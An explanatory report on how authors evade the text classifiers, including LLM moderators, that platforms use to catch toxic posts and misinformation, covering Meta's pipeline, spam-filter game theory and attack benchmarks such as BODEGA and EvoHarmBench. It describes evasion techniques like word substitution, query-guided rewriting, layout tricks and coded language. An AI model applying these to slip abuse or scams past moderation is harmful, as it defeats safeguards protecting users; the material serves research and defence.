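# Why the text classifiers that moderate online platforms can be attacked: toxic-content and misinformation detection against users who adapt

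## How platforms use text classifiers to moderate posts

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules or the law, then removing them, limiting their reach or attaching a warning. Volunteers can moderate a small forum, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has too many posts for people to review them all. Users of the two networks post billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), and Meta's *Detecting violations* puts the number of human reviewers at more than 15,000. At even one billion posts a day, each reviewer would have to check more than 60,000 daily.

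Software screens most posts. For written posts, the usual tool is a text classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a score or a label, such as toxic or not toxic. "Toxic" in this field roughly means abusive or rude enough to drive people out of a conversation. Some people who write abusive, fraudulent or false posts notice which ones disappear and change their wording, so the classifier then has to handle text written to evade it.

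### One post through the pipeline

Details differ between platforms, but Meta has published enough about its system to follow a post through it. Suppose a user writes a threatening reply under a stranger's photograph.

Software first compares the reply with material that Meta has already judged. If a new item matches or nearly matches a known violation, the system acts on it, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). This works well for memes and hoaxes that thousands of people copy, but less well when a small difference changes the meaning. Meta gives the example of a false headline about public health. A screenshot of the headline should also be removed, but a nearly identical image should stay up if two changed words make the headline true.

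A newly written threat matches nothing on file, so a classifier scores it, for example 0.93 out of 1 for violent threats. A separate system, which Meta calls its enforcement technology, then uses the score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. The simplest rule for this decision is a threshold, the score above which the platform acts on a post, and a platform can use several. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) in effect describes two. The system may remove a post automatically when it is nearly certain of a violation, and it queues the post for human review when it is less certain. A post scoring 0.93 might be removed immediately, one scoring 0.70 might be queued for review, and one scoring 0.20 would stay up.

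Meta sums up the possible outcomes as "remove, reduce and inform". A reduced post stays online but reaches fewer people. Informing means adding a label or warning, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the claim.

If the reply goes to the queue, its place there depends on how much harm it could do, how fast people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules (Meta, 2024). Reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported, much of it trivial or harmless. The reviewer's decision settles the case and becomes a training example for the next version of the model. The reply's author can appeal, and if the classifier missed the threat, the person who received it can still report it. Under the newer systems described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), both routes remain open, and people make the final decision on appeals over disabled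 accounts.

### Two kinds of mistake

A classifier can go wrong by passing a harmful post or flagging a harmless one. The invented figures below cover 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful post** | 900 (caught) | 100 (missed) |
| **Harmless post** | 990 (wrongly flagged) | 98,010 (left alone) |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%. Precision is low despite the high recall and low false positive rate because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

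Raising the threshold makes a classifier flag fewer harmless posts but miss more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* reproduces his remarks, in which he said "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. Operators of small sites face the same choice. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives the example of a friendly message that contains a swear word. A standard toxicity model flags the message at its default setting, but a model that looks only for severe toxicity does not.

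Meta publishes precision, the share of removals that were correct, which is easily confused with the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that were removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was an error. It also puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Because nearly all posts are harmless, the false positive rate must also be around 0.1% or lower. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% and 92% for the two platforms by mid-2026. All these figures describe the whole pipeline, including reviewers, rather than any one classifier.

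Recall figures are harder to find. Meta has said that, for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. That is a share of the content Meta acted on, not of all violating content. A threat that the classifier missed and nobody reported is not counted, so the figure could stay above 90% while evasion grew. The closest check is prevalence, Meta's estimate of how common violating content is, based on labelled samples. This estimate depends on how reviewers label the samples, and Meta attributed several rises in 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training.

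Even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cited the company's figure of about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in an opinion on Meta's special treatment of prominent accounts. At 99% accuracy, Meta would still make about a million mistakes a day.

### From word lists to written policies

The oldest automatic filter is a list of forbidden words. It costs little to run and is easy to understand, but it flags a listed word even in a quotation or a joke, and misses the word if a user changes one letter. *Case as Judge* (2026) groups keyword filters with two later tools, hash matching (which compares digital fingerprints of files) and trained classifiers, and notes that automated methods remain sensitive to variation in language.

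A trained classifier learns its rule from examples. People label a large number of posts, the model predicts a label for each, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the labels. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowd-workers to label more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, trained a classifier on those labels and used it to score 63 million more comments. By their measures, the classifier did as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd-workers.

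*Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) handles those comments in a way that is typical of the field. It describes a set of about 115,000 comments, each labeled by majority vote among annotators. Some 69,500 were used for training, 23,160 for tuning and 23,178 for the final test. A model's published accuracy normally comes from test comments like these, which were not used to train it. The mix of comments in such tests is artificial. In a companion set labeled for toxicity, exactly 10% of comments are toxic, whereas Meta removes under 1% of what people post. The test comments also come from the same pool as the training comments, and the people who wrote them did not have this classifier in mind.

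Early classifiers mostly counted words and short strings of characters. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, changed the usual method. Google first trained it to fill in hidden words in a large amount of ordinary text. Others could then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled posts. Because BERT represents each word in the context of the words around it, a fine-tuned version can distinguish a threat from a report of a threat better than a word list can. But the model learns the platform's policy only through the labels, so if the platform changes its definition of harassment, somebody has to label new examples and train the model again.

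An LLM moderator removes that step by using a large language model to judge posts against the platform's written policy. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. Changing the rule can be as quick as editing a paragraph. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) lists intermediate forms, including language models that developers fine-tune on labelled posts and "guardrail" models built for safety checks, and cites Google Ads as already using an LLM to review content.

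An LLM moderator can be a classifier with a threshold. Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, receives a post and a policy and is asked whether the post violates the policy. The software compares the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" to produce a probability. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) set the threshold at 0.5. The study tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed, and none agreed reliably with annotators from those communities. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions, which is some evidence for Neumann and Turk's warning that a written policy does not fully control the model that receives it.

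Perspective API, an older toxicity-scoring service from Google's unit Jigsaw that many publishers and researchers have relied on, will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool as reasons.

### Detecting misinformation

Abuse is usually visible in the words of a post, at least to a reader who knows the context. Falsehood is a relation between the words and the world, and researchers have looked for it in several places. Zhou and Zafarani (2018), in *A Survey of Fake News*, sort the methods into four families:

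- Style detectors look for ways of writing that are more common in deceptive text than in honest text.
- Evidence detectors, which the survey calls knowledge-based, compare the claims in a text with known facts.
- Source detectors judge the credibility of whoever wrote or published the item.
- Spread detectors use the pattern in which an item passes from user to user.

Style detectors are text classifiers, and evidence detectors need a text model to work out what a post claims and whether a given fact bears on it. Source detectors can work without analyzing the wording. NewsGuard, which *Supporting verification of news articles with automated search for semantically similar articles* (2021) cites as an example, rates news websites and shows the rating in the reader's browser. Rewording an article doesn't change its publisher's rating, though moving the article to an unrated site might avoid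 that rating. Spread detectors don't depend on wording either, but they have no pattern to examine until a post has been shared.

### How much now rests on automation

Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers since about 2016, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. For most of that time, people handled the cases the classifiers could not settle, but language models are now taking over much of that work. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems. Meta announced a larger change on 19 March 2026. Over several years, it would use more advanced AI for enforcement wherever this consistently beat existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that had supplied human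 moderators and describes the new tools as built on large language models.

Meta (2026) also thinks the technology suits repetitive review of graphic material and "areas where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. There is a reasonable case for this, because a new code word for a drug can go into a written policy on the day someone notices it, while a fine-tuned classifier has to wait for labelled examples. Meta's early tests also look good. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and another found twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But the systems were new, and the people they were used against had had little time to learn what they catch, so the tests don't show how well the same systems will work after a year of attempts to get round them. In *Meta’s Latest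 Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw potentially significant benefits in the plan and called it "not without risk".

In June, the Financial Times reported on how far Meta had shifted moderation to AI. As heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays it, language models had taken over half of all human review requests, and AI was to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also limits the second figure, giving it as above 90% "for some content types". Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, omits that limit and presents a share of tasks as a share of staff.

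The figure of half covers only human review requests, not all moderation. Automatic systems were already making most removals with no reviewer involved, so machines probably made well over half of all decisions before the language models arrived. Meta denies that the aim is to save money. It says that in its own tests the models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations, but employees have since described wrongful removals and depleted teams to the Guardian (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). For an author trying to evade detection, the practical change is that posts the first classifier could not label confidently, which used to go to a person, increasingly go to another model.

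### Random error and an opponent

For a very brief period in late 2025, Meta's false positives more than doubled. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to a bug. Engineers can fix a bug, and it does not adapt to the fix. Typing errors don't adapt either. People in a hurry drop letters more or less at random, so a test set with enough of their posts gives a fair estimate of how often the classifier misclassifies them.

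An author who wants to get a post past a classifier will look for its weak points, whereas typos occur regardless of them. If a classifier has 95% recall on threats, someone who posts a single threat has a 5% chance of getting it through. Someone who rewords it after every removal, with a fresh 5% chance each time, has better than even odds of succeeding by the fourteenth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the author's chance if the platform suspends the account after the third attempt, and understates it if the author works out from each removal which phrase to drop. Other people can also copy the version that got through, making a wording that was rare in the test set common on the platform. The 95% recall measured on the old test set does not reflect that change.

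## Who attacks these classifiers, what they want and what they can do

Email filters faced users who adapt before most of today's social networks existed. When filters began to judge emails by their words, spammers added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, and they kept finding new tricks as engineers improved the filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) modeled this contest as a two-player game, which meant specifying the spammer's goal, knowledge, capabilities and costs. Together, these make up a threat model, a description of the attacker a system has to withstand.

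### Spam filtering as a game

One player, the filter, learns from sample emails to tell spam from legitimate mail. The other, the spammer, can alter spam before it arrives but can't alter anyone else's mail. In the experiments, the spammer earned 20 points for each spam email that got through and lost one for each word it added, so adding more than 20 words to an email would lose more points than the email could earn. The filter gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for letting spam through and lost at least ten for blocking a legitimate email.

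In the first move, the filter is trained as though nobody will try to fool it. Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that gives a word a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks an email when the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold.

The spammer then looks for the change that loses the fewest points while bringing the total under the threshold. Suppose an email is over by 5 and the spammer knows some words with a weight of −2. Adding three of them is enough, and the spammer loses 3 points but gains 20.

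On the third move, the filter takes the spammer's plan into account. For each email that looks harmless, it works out which spam emails the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the spammer's best rewrite of the email $x$. An email that only just passes because of a few words typical of legitimate mail now looks like disguised spam, which it probably is.

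The results below come from a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails, with a ten-point penalty for blocking a legitimate one.

| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

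A filter that caught four in five spam emails caught none once the spammer could add up to 20 words, and a filter designed to account for the added words fully restored the original detection rate. That recovery depends on generous assumptions. The spammer and the filter's designer know each other's payoffs, the spammer knows every weight in the original filter, and the designer knows exactly how the spammer chooses what to add and can adjust the filter afterward.

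Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds, and the version in which spammers add words never settled. Spammers add the words that do most to make a message look legitimate, the next filter gives those words less weight, spammers drop them, and the words then become useful to spammers again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, but a filter designed to anticipate the spammer still did better than the plain filter in every round.

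### What attackers want

Later researchers kept most of this framework. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual threat model for machine learning as goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. For moderation, it is more useful to replace strategy with cost, because what an author will do mostly follows from the other three parts and the cost of each option. Apruzzese and colleagues also call economics the main driver of practical security, for both attackers and defenders.

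An author usually wants their own post to stay up, so they try to get the classifier to miss it. Some attackers instead try to get someone else's harmless post removed, for instance through false reports or comments planted under a news story. Others corrupt the training data, so that the next version of the classifier learns from false examples. Attackers can also swamp the reviewers. Meta's system queues posts that it cannot settle automatically, so a flood of borderline posts would delay the review of real threats.

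NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes evasion as an attack on a system's integrity. It classes attempts to stop other people from getting timely use of the system as attacks on availability. Its third class, attacks on privacy, includes copying a model by studying its answers. Someone trying to get posts past moderation would use such a copy mainly for practice.

Money motivates many evaders. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,002 disguised posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Three of its five categories are largely commercial: advertising, gambling and fraud, and spam. The other two are abuse and pornography. Every post got past moderation before a user reported it, so ordinary account holders do evade these systems, though the collection doesn't measure how often. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues,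 2025) describes advertisers who break the rules in much the same way, using euphemism, disguised words and harmless surrounding text.

Harassers want a particular person to read a post, while people who run influence operations want a large public to believe it. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a hypothetical foreign actor spreading a false alarm about radioactive dust. The platform blocks the headline because it resembles earlier hoaxes, so the actor changes one verb and tries again. Similar messages circulated in a misinformation campaign in Poland in 2020.

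Many people who disguise their words have done nothing wrong. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who respell words such as "lesbian" and "dead" with symbols and numbers because they fear, rightly or wrongly, that TikTok will suppress posts containing them. Some also risk losing income. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) discusses shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly limits who sees an account's posts, and treats coded language as a way for creators to resist moderation they consider excessive.

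People disguise their posts in the same ways whether or not the posts deserve removal. Jian and colleagues list similar-sounding words and split-up characters among the methods of spammers and fraudsters on Chinese platforms, and Chinese internet users have long used both to write about politics under state censorship. A classifier that treated disguise as proof of harm would also flag posts by dissidents and worried teenagers. *EvoHarmBench* avoids this by testing whether a moderator recognises the harm in a post, regardless of whether it notices the disguise. This is the right test, but somebody still has to decide which posts are harmful, and a state censor and a dissident would disagree about that.

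### What an author can see

Dalvi's spammer knows every weight in the filter. Researchers call this white-box access, and few users have it against a large platform. It is more plausible against a small site that moderates with a model anyone can download, such as ShieldGemma, although the site's threshold and written policy may stay private. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

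An author with less access may still see the classifier's scores. Suppose a post scores 0.93 and the threshold for removal is 0.70. Changing one word lowers the score to 0.91, and changing a different word lowers it to 0.78. Neither version would pass, but the author now knows which word to work on. An author who sees only outcomes would learn much less from these attempts, since the platform removes the post both times. Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025), in *CAMOUFLAGE*, make this point about misinformation detectors and argue that attackers of commercial systems usually have to work from the final label alone.

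In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the filter perfectly. Their spammer had only a test account behind the filter, which showed which messages arrived. They proved that for simple filters that add up weights, as naive Bayes does, the spammer can find a disguise that changes the message little, using a manageable number of queries.

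An author can also avoid testing on the platform by practising on a substitute model that does a similar job. Attacks that fool one model often fool another, partly because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. NIST reports that researchers evaded a commercial email filter by training their own copy of it and learning from the copy.

Real platforms can reveal less than any of these set-ups assume. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include an engineer from Meta, call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not know whether anything happened, when, or why. If a post reaches few readers, its author can't easily tell whether the platform demoted it or people found it dull. Feedback may also arrive late or reflect several systems. Much of the research instead studies an author who gets a clear answer from a single classifier after every attempt.

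Real attackers have also needed less skill than that literature suggests. NIST summarises a case in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web-page images that a company's phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. That evidence dates from 2022 and concerns images. Language models have since made text easier to rewrite, and both *EvoHarmBench* and *CAMOUFLAGE* use them to do it automatically, so an unskilled attacker could now use a more sophisticated method.

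### What an author can change

An attacker can change a post's wording, from a single letter to the whole text, or its layout. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, spread a harmful message through harmless text and used spacing, position and emphasis to make it stand out to a reader. A model that receives only the sequence of characters loses much of that pattern. The site limits which layouts an attacker can use. Many comment boxes don't allow coloured or highlighted text, for example, and Yang and colleagues used only formatting that the target platform would accept.

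Authors also choose when to post. A fake ticket offer succeeds if it stays up for the hour before a concert, even if a reviewer removes it the next morning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that it also matters who moves first. If attackers commit to a fixed method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. The defender loses that advantage when an author waits to see what the current classifier blocks and then adapts.

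Finally, an author may have many accounts. If testing gets one suspended, the author can switch to another, and spreading posts across accounts gets around limits on how much each may post. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' threat model has only ordinary accounts and the ability to submit content, as do most of the people in this section.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

These parts fit into one statement. Let $x$ be the post that the author would write if there were no filter, and $x'$ a version they might post instead. The author chooses $x'$ to

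$$\text{maximise } V(x') - C(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') < t$$

where $V$ is the value to the author of having $x'$ read and understood, $C$ is the cost of rewriting $x$ as $x'$, $s$ is the classifier's score and $t$ is the threshold. If even the best passing version costs more than it is worth, the author gives up. Dalvi and colleagues made the same point about spammers, who won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

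An author who can't see the score has to guess whether a version will pass. If $p$ is the chance that the platform catches it and $L$ is what the author loses when that happens, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$(1-p)\,V(x') - C(x, x') - p\,L$$

This assumes that a post earns nothing once the platform catches it, which isn't true of the ticket scam. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) includes a similar loss and interprets it as the future attacks that an exposed attacker can no longer carry out. $L$ is small for someone with hundreds of accounts, while a creator who earns a living from one account may decide not to take the risk.

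Disguising a message more heavily generally lowers its score, but fewer people understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a range from ordinary language, through heavily altered but still widely understood wording, to code only insiders can follow. It places malicious authors in the middle because it assumes they want the largest possible audience. That assumption suits spam and propaganda, but a harasser may need only one person to understand the message.

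The formula also explains why a more accurate classifier may be no harder to evade. An attacker looks for the easiest version that works, so one easy change that the classifier misses is enough, however well it handles the difficult ones. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigned a cost to each change to a phishing site and calculated the lowest cost of a successful evasion. The median was 2 units and did not rise with the detector's accuracy, because the same low-cost changes remained available. Doubling the cost of surface changes raised the median to 4. The reasoning applies to moderation, but the figures don't, because those detectors score a list of features rather than running prose.

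### The reader has to understand the post

Much of the research on adversarial examples began with images. In the standard set-up, an attacker receives a picture that the model classifies correctly and may change its pixels only slightly, so that

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for some small number $\varepsilon$. The intention is that a person sees no difference. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

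They did find attackers who only need to preserve the content, such as a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a system that looks for copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will tolerate it because they want to see the fight.

A moderated post is more like the boxing match than the altered picture. Readers never see what the user would have written without a filter, so they can't compare the post with it, and visible oddities are acceptable if the message comes across. The user can also discard the original and start again. The image rule would fit text badly in any case, because a changed letter is visible. Przybyła and colleagues note that text has no equivalent of imperceptible noise.

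How strange a post can look and still succeed depends on what its readers want. Followers who know what the author is doing will make the effort to decode it, as the boxing viewers do. The target of abuse doesn't want the message but may understand it anyway. A false news story or a scam succeeds only if readers believe it, and strange spelling may put them off. Bethany and colleagues therefore require their rewritten claims to be fluent and grammatical and to keep their meaning. This requirement is stricter than the one for harassment, but far looser than requiring the change to be invisible.

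A measure of an attack's success must also account for whether readers can still understand the post. Otherwise, an attack could succeed by turning the post into nonsense. *EvoHarmBench* scores each rewritten post by multiplying whether it passed the moderator (0 or 1) by how recognisable the harmful intent remains, so unreadable text scores zero. A language model assigns the second number. When people checked a sample of posts that had passed, they agreed with 83.8% of the model's verdicts that the harm was still recognisable. Yang and colleagues asked human participants instead, which is slower but measures what the post's author cares about.

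Researchers often require an attacker's rewrite to keep the original meaning, but a rewrite that changes some of the meaning can still get the message across. In one of Przybyła and colleagues' tests, an attack program tried 26 versions of a sentence that the classifier had labelled as propaganda with about 95% certainty. Replacing the opening "Despite" with "Given" flipped the label. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning, although the two words make nearly opposite connections. The substitution would fail a strict test of meaning, but a propagandist might still accept it because the rest of the sentence makes the same political point.

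### A scam advertiser and a harasser

Two invented examples show how authors' choices depend on what they would have to give up. An advertiser posts a link to join a savings club called Golden Acorn and says it will double people's money in a week. A member of a village choir posts that everybody wishes Robin would stop singing. Both posts score 0.95, above the threshold of 0.70, and each would be worth 100 points to its author if it stayed up.

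Each author considers three rewrites. The first uses odd spelling. The second uses a private joke. The choir has called Robin's voice "the kettle" for months, so the harasser could write that the kettle is on again. The third uses mild, ordinary wording. The harasser could remark that the choir was a little loud tonight, and the other author could write a cheerful post about looking after one's savings and keep the link. The table shows value minus cost for each rewrite, and for simplicity both authors' versions of a rewrite get the same score.

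| Rewrite | Score | Advertiser | Harasser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spelling | 0.60 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 5 = 65 |
| Private joke | 0.10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 90 − 5 = 85 |
| Mild wording | 0.55 | 70 − 20 = 50 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The versions with odd spelling, mild wording and the joke all get past the classifier. The advertiser chooses mild wording because a mild post with a link can still bring in customers, whereas strangers distrust odd spelling and don't know the joke. The harasser chooses the joke because the one intended reader understands it, and mild wording would take the cruelty out of the post.

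The advertiser needs more resources because it has to produce hundreds of different versions of a post. Once the platform has judged one, it can remove near-copies automatically. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that finding one adversarial example takes few resources, but building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common takes many more.

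The advertiser has to include a link, which makes the post easier to catch. Lowd and Meek noted that deleting the product's name would hurt a spammer more than deleting most other words, and *Strategic Classification* (2015) makes the same point about a link to malware, without which the message has no purpose. That paper built a classifier using rough estimates of how much such changes hurt a spammer, and tested it on spam reviews. The classifier beat a standard one even when the estimates were inaccurate and spammers did little gaming. A platform that checks where links lead can catch Golden Acorn whatever the post says. The post about the kettle has no part that the harasser must keep, and a moderator would need to know the choir's history to see anything wrong with it.

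Jian and colleagues found that abuse was harder to get past a classifier than gambling and fraud. After 12 rounds of automatic rewriting against seven leading language models, an average of 89.8% of gambling and fraud posts passed with their intent still recognisable, compared with 62.5% of abusive posts. One possible reason is that a scam can look like ordinary business, while an insult that strangers can recognise still reads as an insult. But the test can miss insults that only their target would recognise, because its judge lacks the target's context. It would probably record the kettle joke as a failed attack because the harmful meaning seemed to have disappeared, although Robin would understand it at once.

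## How much accuracy is lost when authors adapt

The accuracy figures developers publish are usually clean accuracy, the share of an unaltered test set that the classifier labels correctly. To measure what happens when authors adapt, researchers let an attacker alter the same posts within stated limits and run the test again. The new score, called adversarial accuracy, depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and someone may later find a stronger attack that lowers it.

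The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts that get past the classifier and keep their meaning. It is most useful when measured only on harmful posts that the classifier caught in their original wording, because a post it would have missed anyway needs no attack. Many papers also use "success rate" for the share of texts whose label changed, whether or not they kept their meaning. "Flip rate" is a clearer name for that looser measure, and the gap between the two rates can be very large.

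### A million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1% are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful posts and leaves 980,100 of the 990,000 harmless ones alone, so its accuracy is 989,600 out of a million, or 98.96%. The users who wrote the 9,500 caught posts then rewrite them, and 80% of the rewrites evade the classifier.

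| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Harmful posts missed | 500 | 8,100 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Recall | 95% | 19% |
| Precision | 49% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 98.96% | 98.20% |

After the attack, the classifier misses four in five harmful posts, but its accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point because 99% of all posts are harmless and nobody altered those. A program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99%, which is higher than this classifier's accuracy even before the attack.

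If $\pi$ is the share of posts that are harmful, $R$ the recall, $A$ the accuracy and $S$ the attack success rate on caught posts, the new recall and accuracy are

$$R' = R\,(1-S) \qquad A' = A - \pi R S$$

In the example, $\pi R S$ is 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.0076. Research test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful texts. If half the posts were harmful, the same classifier would have a clean accuracy of 97% and an adversarial accuracy of 59%. The same attack can therefore lower accuracy by 38 percentage points in a paper and by 0.76 points on a platform.

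The example also assumes that everyone whose post is caught tries again. If only one in ten did, 760 posts would get through and recall would be 87.4%. The benchmarks below estimate how often an attempt works, but not how many people make one.

### How BODEGA scores an attack

Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, short for "Benchmark fOr aDversarial Example Generation in credibility Assessment", to compare attacks on misinformation detectors. It has four tasks, each with a yes-or-no answer:

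- Hyperpartisan news: does this article come from a strongly partisan outlet? The classifier has only the writing to go on.
- Propaganda: does this sentence use a technique such as flag-waving?
- Fact checking: does the attached evidence from Wikipedia support this claim or refute it?
- Rumours: does this Twitter thread begin with a post from an unreliable source?

Each task has around 400 texts to attack. Six of the eight attack programs replace words, one changes characters and one paraphrases the whole text. BERT-ATTACK, the strongest overall, hides each word in turn to find those that most affect the classifier's score. It then tries replacements suggested by a language model until the label changes. The paraphrasing program produces about a dozen versions without using the score, and succeeds if any of them passes. The other seven use the score to choose their changes.

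Przybyła and colleagues ran these attacks on four classifiers. The smallest was a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, with about a million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The others were BERT and two versions of Google's Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The attackers could query the classifier as often as they liked and see its score each time. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms reveal almost no such information. The results are therefore better evidence of how many weak points a classifier has than of how many an ordinary user would find.

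For each text, BODEGA multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{label changed} \times \text{similarity of meaning} \times \text{similarity of characters}$$

The first number is 1 if the label flipped and 0 if it did not. The second comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The third is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

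where "edits" means the smallest number of characters that somebody would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Ten edits to a 200-character post give 0.95.

When BERT-ATTACK took on the BERT classifier for hyperpartisan news, it flipped 96% of the articles. The flipped articles had an average meaning similarity of 0.64 and an average character similarity of 0.97. The score is therefore about 0.96 × 0.64 × 0.97 ≈ 0.60, which matches the published figure. (BODEGA actually scores each text and then takes the average, so multiplying the averages is only approximate.)

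Like the *EvoHarmBench* score, this one gives gibberish a low score, but it also penalises a faithful paraphrase for using different letters. A rewrite with a meaning similarity of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.4 scores 0.36, even if every reader would understand it. The score therefore undervalues attacks that rewrite a whole claim, as CAMOUFLAGE does.

### Results by task

The table below gives BERT-ATTACK's flip rates and its average number of queries per text. The middle columns average over all four classifiers and count any change of label, including when a classifier starts to flag a harmless text. The last two columns better reflect an evader's situation because they cover only non-credible texts that BERT had flagged before the attack.

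| Task | Flip rate, all texts | Queries | Flip rate, caught texts (BERT) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 910 | 95% | 754 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 76 | 79% | 100 |
| Fact checking | 83% | 153 | 62% | 207 |
| Rumours | 62% | 860 | 69% | 366 |

Attacks on long texts, such as news articles and Twitter threads, generally took several hundred queries. At one post a minute, 860 queries would take more than 14 hours, and few platforms would let one account continue that long. A propaganda sentence took 76 queries on average, which is still a lot for one person but would be manageable for somebody with a program and a supply of accounts.

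Larger models did not consistently resist these attacks better, though they generally classify unaltered text more accurately. The BiLSTM was the easiest to fool, but among the other three models, BERT was the hardest to fool on every task except hyperpartisan news. In fact checking, the best attack on caught texts scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma model, which is 27% higher, although Gemma was more accurate on the original texts. Przybyła and colleagues offer no explanation. Better accuracy on unaltered text did not bring better robustness here, but this does not show that size itself makes a model weaker, because the training also differed. They adjusted all of BERT's parameters but trained only a small add-on for Gemma.

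These models are now outdated. Even this generation of Gemma dates from early 2024, and platforms are moving to far more capable language models. The newer models can still be evaded, though. In 2026, *EvoHarmBench* found that most of its rewritten posts got past seven leading ones.

### Does the altered text still mean the same?

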